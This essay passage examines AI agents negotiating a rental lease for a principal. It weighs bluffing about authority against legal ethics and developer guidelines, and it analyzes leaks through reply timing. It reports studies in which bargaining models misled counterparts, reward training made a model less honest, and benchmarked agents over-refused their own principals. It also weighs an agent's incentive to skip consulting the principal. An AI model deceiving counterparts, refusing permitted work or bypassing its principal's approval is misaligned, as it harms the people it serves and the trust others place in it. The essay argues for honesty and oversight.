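Dana's agent may need these replies if a property manager says that the owner has to approve the lease, but it should not use the tactic itself. If it has accepted $1,780 with the dog, which is within its authority, there is probably already a lease, and claiming that Dana now wants $1,740 would be false and useless. Dana does have to approve a rent of $1,900, and the agent should say so when that rent first comes up, because a landlord who hears it only after an apparent agreement will reasonably suspect a trick.

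### Four answers to the landlord

Suppose the landlord will allow the dog, asks for $1,850, and wants to know how high the agent can go.

The agent could reply, "I would have to ask Dana about $1,850." This is true, and it prevents him from later claiming that he thought the agent could sign at that rent. But it reveals that her auto-accept threshold is below $1,850, and it suggests that she might say yes. The larger danger is that he will keep asking. If he thinks the threshold is between $1,700 and $1,900, four questions of the form "could you sign at this rent?" would narrow it to a $12.50 range. The agent should therefore respond only to actual offers and decline to discuss hypothetical ones. Ideally, Dana will have told it beforehand whether it may mention her threshold at all.

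Suppose Dana has allowed her agent to agree to rent of up to $1,800 a month, and the agent tells the landlord, "I cannot go above $1,750 without her." This lie hides her real limit, and if it gets her the apartment at $1,750 instead of $1,800, she saves $600 over the year. But the landlord may reply, "Then ask her." The agent must then either bother Dana with a question she has already answered or invent her reply, and a false report that she has approved something could bind her. If the agent signs at $1,790 ten minutes later without mentioning her, the landlord will know that it lied and may stop believing its true statements too.

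An agent that says "I will not discuss my authority" is being honest and reveals nothing, provided that it gives the same answer whenever anyone asks. If it refuses to answer only when it is able to concede more, the refusal soon reveals that it can. Refusing also does nothing to persuade the landlord that $1,850 is too high, and it doesn't clearly warn him about what the agent may sign. The agent can give that warning by adding that there is no lease until Dana confirms it herself.

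Finally, Dana could narrow the mandate before the talks begin, so that the agent must ask her about anything above $1,750. The agent can then truthfully say so, and she can back it up with a signed statement, but the agent can no longer accept $1,780 at 2 a.m. The change has to be real. If she tells the agent to *say* $1,750 but to accept $1,800 if the landlord pushes, its actual authority is still $1,800 and the sentence is still false. Even after a real change, the agent must not say that $1,750 is the most she would pay.

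### What lawyers may say

ABA Model Rule 4.1(a) bars a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. Under the official comment, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are ordinarily not statements of material fact. The law firm Stinson applies the comment to a buyer's lawyer who has authority to pay $15 a share and says that $12 is "all I will offer". Stinson reads the comment as implying that everyone involved knows not to rely on such remarks.

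In Formal Opinion 06-439, the American Bar Association's ethics committee tried to distinguish acceptable bargaining statements from false claims of fact. *Ethical Negotiations* (Hierschbiel, 2008) quotes its example of a company whose board has authorized a settlement above $50. The company's lawyer may say that the client does not wish to pay more than $50, but may not say that the board has formally disapproved any higher figure, because the board never did so. According to ABA Journal's *Rules Of The Game*, the committee also warned lawyers not to phrase a bargaining position as a false factual claim, even by accident.

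By this standard, a lawyer for Dana could probably say "she doesn't want to pay more than $1,750" but not "she has told me not to go above $1,750". The agent's false sentence is closer to the second, because it is also a claim about Dana's instructions.

Formal Opinion 93-370 concerns judges who help settle cases. As Spahn (2000) summarizes it, a lawyer may not lie to the judge about settlement authority and may not reveal it without the client's consent, and the judge may not demand to know it. According to the opinion, some puffery between opposing lawyers may be an acceptable convention.

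Lawyers disagree about how far these opinions reach. Indisputably's blog post *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* argues that a lawyer's authority and the client's bottom line are both material facts, so opponents should be able to rely on a lawyer's statements about either. In *Misrepresenting the Client’s “Bottom Line”*, Dolak argues that a lawyer may ordinarily misstate the bottom line in private talks, though a stricter rule applies when a judge is mediating. Dolak seems right about the bottom line, since the committee itself said that a lawyer who downplays a client's willingness to compromise ordinarily makes no false statement of material fact. On authority, the example of the board makes Indisputably's view more convincing. Hierschbiel also thinks a knowing lie about authority would probably break Rule 4.1, and suggests declining to answer.

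A lawyer can face a fraud claim merely for implying that someone has authority they lack. In Jeska v. Mulhall, an Oregon case that Hierschbiel cites, a seller's lawyer told the buyers that "it was a lot of property for the money". This implied that the seller had the power to transfer the property, which the lawyer knew was untrue, and the court upheld a fraud claim against him. Oregon's courts can also treat a lie as material even if it deceives nobody.

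The rule is hard to apply. Todd, writing for the D.C. Bar, describes a study in which many respondents failed to identify a material fact in a negotiation. An AI agent might find it easier to follow a stricter rule that lets it keep quiet but forbids it to say anything false.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, comes close to that stricter rule. Anthropic wants Claude to help the people it works with or on behalf of without acting deceptively. It also expects Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests.

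In a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic says honesty is "even more crucial in Claude's case" than in a human's, because people need to be able to trust what increasingly capable and influential systems tell them about the world and about the systems themselves. An agent describing its own authority is telling people something about itself, so this reason applies.

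Claude may still keep secrets. *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* says that if a company asks Claude to keep its system prompt (the company's standing instructions) confidential, Claude should not reveal the prompt, but should tell anyone who asks that a confidential one exists. By analogy, Dana's agent may refuse to disclose her $1,800 threshold, but may not deny having one or give a false figure.

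OpenAI's Model Spec states its default rule against misleading people in terms of the user, so it is less clear what a model owes a landlord on the other side of the deal.

### How honest are bargaining models?

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba by having each bargain against a copy of itself over cheap groceries and household goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and some price always suited both. For up to six rounds, both sides sent a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some trials both sides knew both limits, and in others one side or both knew only their own limit and a likely range for the other's. Each model went through 320 trials.

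Another model then rated how honest the agents were about their limits, on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model. Outright lies were rare. In a more typical case, a seller who could have gone down to $1.29 for rice called $1.95 a fair price. But in one exchange, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 twice misrepresented its cost and claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

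Rule 4.1 would probably allow a lawyer to say most of this, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's constitution. The two Claude models had the lowest average honesty scores, 1.11 for Opus 4.7 and 1.23 for Sonnet 4.6, compared with about 1.36 for each of the others. The gaps are small, and the judge, GPT-5.2, was one of the five models tested. Still, a developer's written rule against deception is not enough to show that its models won't mislead anyone when they bargain.

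The other side was mildly credulous, averaging 2.25 to 2.69 on a similar scale where 2 meant that the agent evaluated claims critically. Even so, the better-informed side did worse with all five models. When only the seller knew both limits, a Sonnet 4.6 buyer took 70% of the gains, and when only the buyer knew them, the seller took 68%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side moved toward it, and that the informed side's misleading claims were not credible enough to change the price.

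The experiment can't show how an honest agent would do against a dishonest one, which is what Dana would want to know, because each model bargained against itself. A model that does this gets both the buyer's share and the seller's, so its average is always half the available gains when it closes a deal. All five models earned about the same average despite their different honesty scores, but that doesn't show whether dishonesty helps.

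Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its share of the gains. Training it as a buyer moved prices in its favor by about 45% of the available gains and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training it as a seller lowered the score by up to 0.72. In one version, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer typically lost money. When the trained model played both sides, it closed fewer deals, and total gains fell by as much as 14 percentage points in some conditions.

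Nobody had rewarded the model for deception, so this is a warning to developers who train agents only on the price they get. It is weaker evidence that lying produced the better prices. In the example Miceli-Barone and colleagues give from the model that trained on both roles, the messages stayed bland and the aggressiveness of the offers changed. The study also covers only statements about limits. It did not test whether the agents would lie about their authority, because they had no principal to consult.

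### Should AI agents be allowed to bluff?

The main argument for letting Dana's agent bluff is fairness to Dana. The landlord may say he can't go below $1,850 when he would accept $1,700. If he may exaggerate and her agent may not, she could pay more just because she used software instead of haggling herself. He also expects tenants to understate what they will pay, so her agent would hardly wrong him by doing the same.

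Dolak lists several other justifications for letting lawyers misstate a bottom line. A statement about a bottom line arguably describes an intention rather than a fact, and a bottom line changes with what the other side seems willing to accept. A ban would be unworkable, and because such lies are hard to detect, it would put scrupulous lawyers at a disadvantage.

These reasons are weaker for an AI agent. Dana's threshold is a number in a file, so a claim about it is a claim of fact. Her agent also keeps a record of its instructions and messages, so a lie could be far easier to prove in a later dispute than one that depends on what a client told a lawyer over the phone. A ban on such lies would also be workable, because the agent can always decline to answer.

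The landlord's expectations may differ too. The lawyers' allowance rests on "generally accepted conventions in negotiation", and software has no settled convention yet. Some landlords will assume that an AI agent bluffs like anyone else, but others may believe "I cannot go above $1,750 without her" because they take it as a report of how someone has configured the program.

Schelling's essay may contain the best argument for honesty, although he was not writing about ethics. He imagines a cult whose members can never break a promise made with the words "cross my heart". If everyone knows who belongs, the members have an advantage, because they can make an offer final by saying "$16,000, cross my heart". Anyone else who names a price is only bargaining. An AI agent would have a similar advantage if landlords knew that it never lied about its authority. When it said that it had to ask Dana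 about $1,850, the landlord would believe it. An agent that bluffs loses this advantage, and since the same model may bargain for thousands of tenants, its lies could lead landlords to doubt what it says for any of them.

The argument depends on the landlord knowing which kind of agent he is dealing with, and today he usually doesn't. A signed statement of the agent's authority would help, but only for the claims it covers. Until such statements are common, an honest agent will sometimes get Dana a worse rent than one that lies well. Honesty seems worth that loss, especially since she can recover some of it by narrowing the agent's mandate before the talks start.

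The agent can still bargain hard. It can open at $1,650, point out that the kitchen is dark, keep both of Dana's limits to itself and turn down $1,790 in the hope of a better offer. It should not invent an instruction from her or a cheaper apartment across the street. A lawyer may not invent a rival offer either because, as Dolak notes, claiming to have one is a statement of fact.

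## What a pause to consult tells the other side

An agent can reveal Dana's limits by how long it takes to reply, even if it never mentions them. Suppose it accepts any rent up to $1,800 within seconds, asks her about anything between $1,800 and $1,950, and refuses anything higher within seconds. If the landlord offers the apartment at $1,940 with the dog and hears nothing for forty minutes, he has learned that Dana might pay $1,940.

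An agent can protect most secrets by keeping quiet. In part of *Loyal Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 10,298 samples on whether agents protect their principals' interests, the agent holds private information it doesn't need for its task, so it can leave that information out. Dana's agent has to act on her limits, so its behavior depends on them whatever it says.

### What the landlord can work out

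Suppose the landlord thinks Dana's hard limit is equally likely to be $1,900 or $1,950, and he asks for $1,940. If the limit were $1,900, the agent would refuse at once. So if the agent pauses to consult her, the landlord knows the limit is $1,950.

Now suppose the agent also pauses before 40% of its refusals, and the landlord knows this. After a pause, the chance that the limit is $1,950 is

(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71

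The landlord's doubt helps Dana only if it leads him to lower the rent. Suppose he could rent to someone else for $1,800, and that Dana would agree to any rent within her limit. If he holds out for $1,940, he gains $140 a month when her limit is $1,950 and nothing when it is $1,900. If he drops to $1,900, he gains $100 a month either way. Holding out is better for him if he is more than about 71% (100 ÷ 140) sure that her limit is $1,950. Pausing before 40% of refusals is therefore just enough to make him indifferent. If the agent paused before only 20% of them, the landlord would be 83% sure and would hold out as if there were no decoys.

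He can also repeat the offer. If the agent decides afresh each time whether to pause, three pauses in a row at $1,940 raise his confidence to 94%. The agent should decide once for each price and remember the decision.

He can find the limit itself by varying the price. Suppose he thinks it could be any of 16 values, from $1,810 to $1,960 in steps of $10. He asks for $1,890, then $1,930, $1,950 and $1,960. The agent pauses at the first three and refuses the fourth at once, so the limit is $1,950. Four replies are enough because each one halves the number of possible values.

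A landlord could hardly do this openly, because he would have to raise his price after every pause, and Dana might accept one of the earlier offers. But he could start at $2,000 and come down by $10 at a time, which looks like ordinary bargaining. If the agent refuses the first five offers within seconds but pauses at $1,950, he stops coming down.

If the agent has truthfully told the other negotiator that it needs Dana's approval above $1,800, he will expect a pause at $1,940. The instant refusal at $1,960 then reveals information about Dana's limit, because he can infer that the agent didn't need to ask her. The agent should take as long to refuse $1,960 as it takes to ask about $1,940.

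### When delay looks like strength

Economists have mostly studied delays that bargainers choose. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987), each side decides how long to wait between offers, and bargainers wait to signal that their position is strong. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992) extends the idea to a buyer and a seller who both have secrets. Someone who expects to gain a lot from a deal is more impatient and concedes earlier, so a long wait suggests that the bargainer has little to gain. The two sides trade whenever both can benefit, but only after a costly delay.

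Dana's pause means nearly the opposite, because it happens only at rents she might accept. The bargainers in these models delay on purpose, whereas her agent waits because it needs her answer. A landlord who couldn't tell these delays apart would learn less from a pause. He usually can when dealing with an AI agent, because if it answered his last five messages in seconds, there is no obvious reason for it to take forty minutes over the sixth except to consult her.

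Faster software doesn't remove strategic delay either. In Admati and Perry's model, the delay persists even when the minimum time between offers is very short.

An AI agent can also act more patient than its principal is. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the prompts told both sides how much each would lose by waiting, and these settings explained 90% of the variation the design produced in how the gains were divided. Dana could have her agent bargain as if she were in no hurry, but this would help only if the landlord believed it. The agents in that study also took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory, and the delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the available gains under the study's assumptions about how much is lost each round.

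### Whether people notice

The best experimental evidence comes from *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023). Each buyer had a secret value between 0 and 100 for a voucher. If the buyer rejected the seller's first price, the seller could name one more, but both sides' payoffs were then cut by 20%. Buyers took longer to reject an offer when rejecting it meant giving up more.

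In one experiment, 66 participants saw how long earlier buyers had taken to reject an offer and chose a new price for each. Of these, 57 tended to ask more from the slower buyers. They earned 14.1 units on average, compared with 11.6 for sellers in the original bargaining, who had not seen the times. In a second experiment, buyers who knew that sellers could see their response times replied faster, but those times still reflected what the voucher was worth to them.

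In the second experiment, sellers who could see the timing from the start mostly ignored it, and only those who had first bargained without it used it. Konovalov and Krajbich also surveyed 179 people who bargain, and 44% said they pay attention to how long the other side takes to respond.

*The Value of Response Time Information in Supply Chain Bargaining* (Chen, Zhao and Thonemann, 2023) reports another laboratory study, in which suppliers bargained with retailers who did not know the suppliers' costs. Wholesale prices and the suppliers' profits were lower when response times were visible.

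Data from eBay are less alarming. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich, 2025) reports that buyers and sellers take hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. But the pattern was half as strong for rejections, and a slow rejection made buyers less likely to make another offer. If landlords behave like those buyers, a slow "no" from Dana's agent may lose her the apartment instead of raising the rent.

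All these studies measured people's hesitation, which varies gradually and has many causes. When an AI agent answers in seconds unless it needs approval, a delay is a much clearer signal. An individual landlord may still miss it, but a property company that logs every message and often deals with the same agent is much more likely to notice.

### Offers and wording leak too

Hiding the pause doesn't help much if the agent's offers reveal the same thing. Suppose Dana's agent proposes $1,640, $1,720, $1,760 and then $1,780. Each increase is half the one before, and if the pattern continues, the remaining increases add up to $20, so the landlord can work out that the agent is heading for $1,800.

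Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, used 3,000 simulated negotiations to test how much an observer could learn this way. The agents had secret budgets and moved toward them by a fixed formula. Three prediction programs, trained on earlier negotiations, guessed the budget to within 5% of the possible range in 82% to 83% of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range would have succeeded in about 10%. When Rani added random amounts to the offers, large in the early rounds and smaller later, the programs' accuracy fell to between 33% and 40%.

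The randomness reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97% to 90% and made negotiations take about 1.4 times as long. Rani reports slightly better outcomes, but measures them as the agreed price divided by the agent's limit, so a higher ratio means that a buyer like Dana pays more. On a limit of $1,950, the reported change from 0.890 to 0.908 would raise her rent by about $35 a month.

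The 83% figure probably overstates the risk from a language model, whose offers are less regular than a formula's. But the observer in these simulations only watched, whereas a landlord can choose his offers to provoke a revealing reply. Rani also lists reply times as a leak but randomizes only the offers.

What an agent says when it pauses to consult can weaken its principal's position. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent selling a used car for an owner who wants to hide how eager she is to sell. A buyer offers $11,500 in cash, below her private minimum of $12,000. The agent replies that $11,500 works, says it will check with her, and adds that she seems "pretty motivated". After that, the buyer has little reason to raise his offer, whatever she says. The agent should say "I'll take that to her" instead of "that should work, let me just check with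 her".

PrincipalBench is a benchmark of 75 tasks. The failures it counts include refusing reasonable requests from the agent's own principal. Nine of the 13 models tested failed the principal in at most 20% of runs. Three others failed in 54% to 75% of runs, mostly by refusing too much.

Li and Shi also wrote a set of rules for the agent's prompt, such as keeping every offer strictly inside the private limit and declining questions without naming what it is holding back. The rules helped some models but made others too guarded. In a small test, an agent following the rules refused its own principal's request in 9 of 12 runs because it mistook her for the other side. Labeling each message with the kind of person the agent was talking to cut that to 3. Dana's agent also needs to keep the two conversations apart, because it can't ask her a useful question while being secretive with her.

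### Ways to hide the pause

| Remedy | What it hides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to every offer after the same interval | Which offers went to Dana, if she answers in time | Slower replies, even to good offers |
| Pause at random before some refusals | Part of the difference between asking and refusing | Delays that may not change the landlord's behavior |
| Settle likely offers with Dana before talks begin | The pause, for offers she has covered | She decides before she knows how the talks will go |
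| Ask Dana about every offer | Which offers needed her approval | More of her time, and her own hesitation may show |
| Ask in the background while bargaining continues | The pause, if the agent counters other offers the same way | The landlord's offer may lapse |

Fixed reply times worked well in the laboratory. In one version of the bargaining game, Konovalov and Krajbich revealed every buyer's answer after 11 seconds, however quickly the buyer had decided. The sellers' next offers were then unrelated to how long the buyers had taken to decide.

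Dana would need a much longer interval, perhaps two hours. If she takes longer than that on one question in five, the agent can reply "I can't accept that today" in those cases. That is true whether it is refusing the offer or still waiting for her, but she may lose a lease she wanted.

The interval also delays good deals. A lease at $1,780 with the dog saves Dana $2,040 over the year compared with her hard limit, so a 5% chance of losing it during the wait costs her about $100. The agent can avoid this by immediately accepting anything up to $1,800, since the landlord can't raise the rent on a lease he has already agreed to, whatever he learns from the acceptance. He would then know that a delayed reply means his price is above $1,800, but he still couldn't tell from the delay whether a price of $1,940 or $1,960 was within her limit.

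Random pauses have to resemble real ones. If Dana usually takes forty minutes to answer and sleeps from eleven to seven, a three-minute pause at 2 a.m. won't fool anyone who has dealt with her agent for a week.

The agent can avoid pausing by consulting Dana beforehand. Once she has seen the apartment, she might tell the agent that it may agree to $1,880 for this one but should refuse anything higher. But she gives up the chance to reconsider at $1,900 if better apartments turn out to be scarce. The agent will still have to pause if the landlord brings up something neither it nor Dana expected, such as the parking space.

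If the agent asks its principal about every offer, even hopeless ones, eight offers at $15 of her time each cost her $120. She may also start approving offers without reading them. The landlord could still learn something from how long she takes, because people take longer over tempting offers. Also using a fixed reply time would fix that, but it wouldn't reduce the burden on her.

Asking in the background is probably the best method during live talks. When the landlord asks for $1,940, the agent immediately proposes $1,790 and separately texts Dana, "If he won't go lower, may I accept $1,940 with the dog?" It should make a similar counteroffer if he asks for $1,960 instead, so that he sees no difference. The drawback is that a counteroffer normally leaves him free to refuse $1,940 if Dana later approves it, though most landlords would still be glad to get the rent they asked for. If the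 apartment is in demand, the agent can instead ask a genuine question, such as when the keys would be ready, because a question usually leaves his offer open.

For Dana's lease, the agent should settle the likely rents with her first and ask her in the background about anything else. If the landlord negotiates by email, the agent can also answer him twice a day, as many people do.

### Is a decoy pause deceptive?

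An agent can wait before replying without lying, and it doesn't owe the landlord a reply at any particular speed. A fixed reply time doesn't mislead him, and it works just as well if he knows about it. But an agent that pauses at $2,000 to make him think Dana is considering it, when she isn't, is trying to deceive him. If it also says "let me check with her" and doesn't check, it has lied.

Secret decoys would also be bad for Dana. The 71% figure above depends on the landlord knowing that the agent sometimes pauses for no reason. If he thinks the agent is asking her every time it pauses, a decoy at $2,000 convinces him that she might pay $2,000. He may then hold out for a rent she would never accept, and she could lose the apartment.

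An agent that uses random pauses should therefore say so at the start, for example "I sometimes wait before replying, whether or not I need to ask Dana." Rani also suggests announcing a randomized policy because a counterparty who knows that the signals are unreliable may bargain more cooperatively, though this remains untested.

Developers should also be careful about training agents to be tough and secretive. Li and Shi recount that Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Dropping that training for Opus 4.8 made the model more honest, but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

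### A reason not to ask

Because pausing to consult Dana gives information to the other side, an agent that wants good terms for her has a reason not to ask. When asking costs her $45, the agent should ask about the no-dog lease if the chance that she would refuse it is above 2.5%. If the pause would also worsen her terms by $200 on average, the cost of asking rises to $245 and the threshold to nearly 14%. An agent that puts the chance of a refusal at 10% would then accept the no-dog lease without asking her.

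At $1,940 with the dog, the agent must ask her before signing, but it could protect her secret by refusing at once. Her instructions arguably allow this, since she told it to ask before *agreeing* to more than $1,800, though she might then never learn that she could have had the apartment.

Liu's benchmark can't measure how strong this temptation is, because it doesn't count a question to the principal as disclosure or score information leaked through the sequence of offers. In a real market, a developer who rewarded an agent for the rents it obtained could unintentionally teach it that asking its principal questions lowers its reward.

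Secrecy should affect when and how the agent asks, but not whether it asks. If a pause leads the landlord to hold out for $1,940, Dana may pay more or lose the apartment, but she can still say no to the lease. If the agent stops asking, it may commit her to a lease she would have refused. The agent also has to estimate the harm from the leak, and Dana has no easy way to check the estimate.

A developer can reduce the agent's incentive to skip consulting Dana by having ordinary code control the timing. The code would send Dana a question whenever her mandate requires one and release every reply to the landlord on the same schedule, so skipping the question would no longer make the agent's replies look more decisive.
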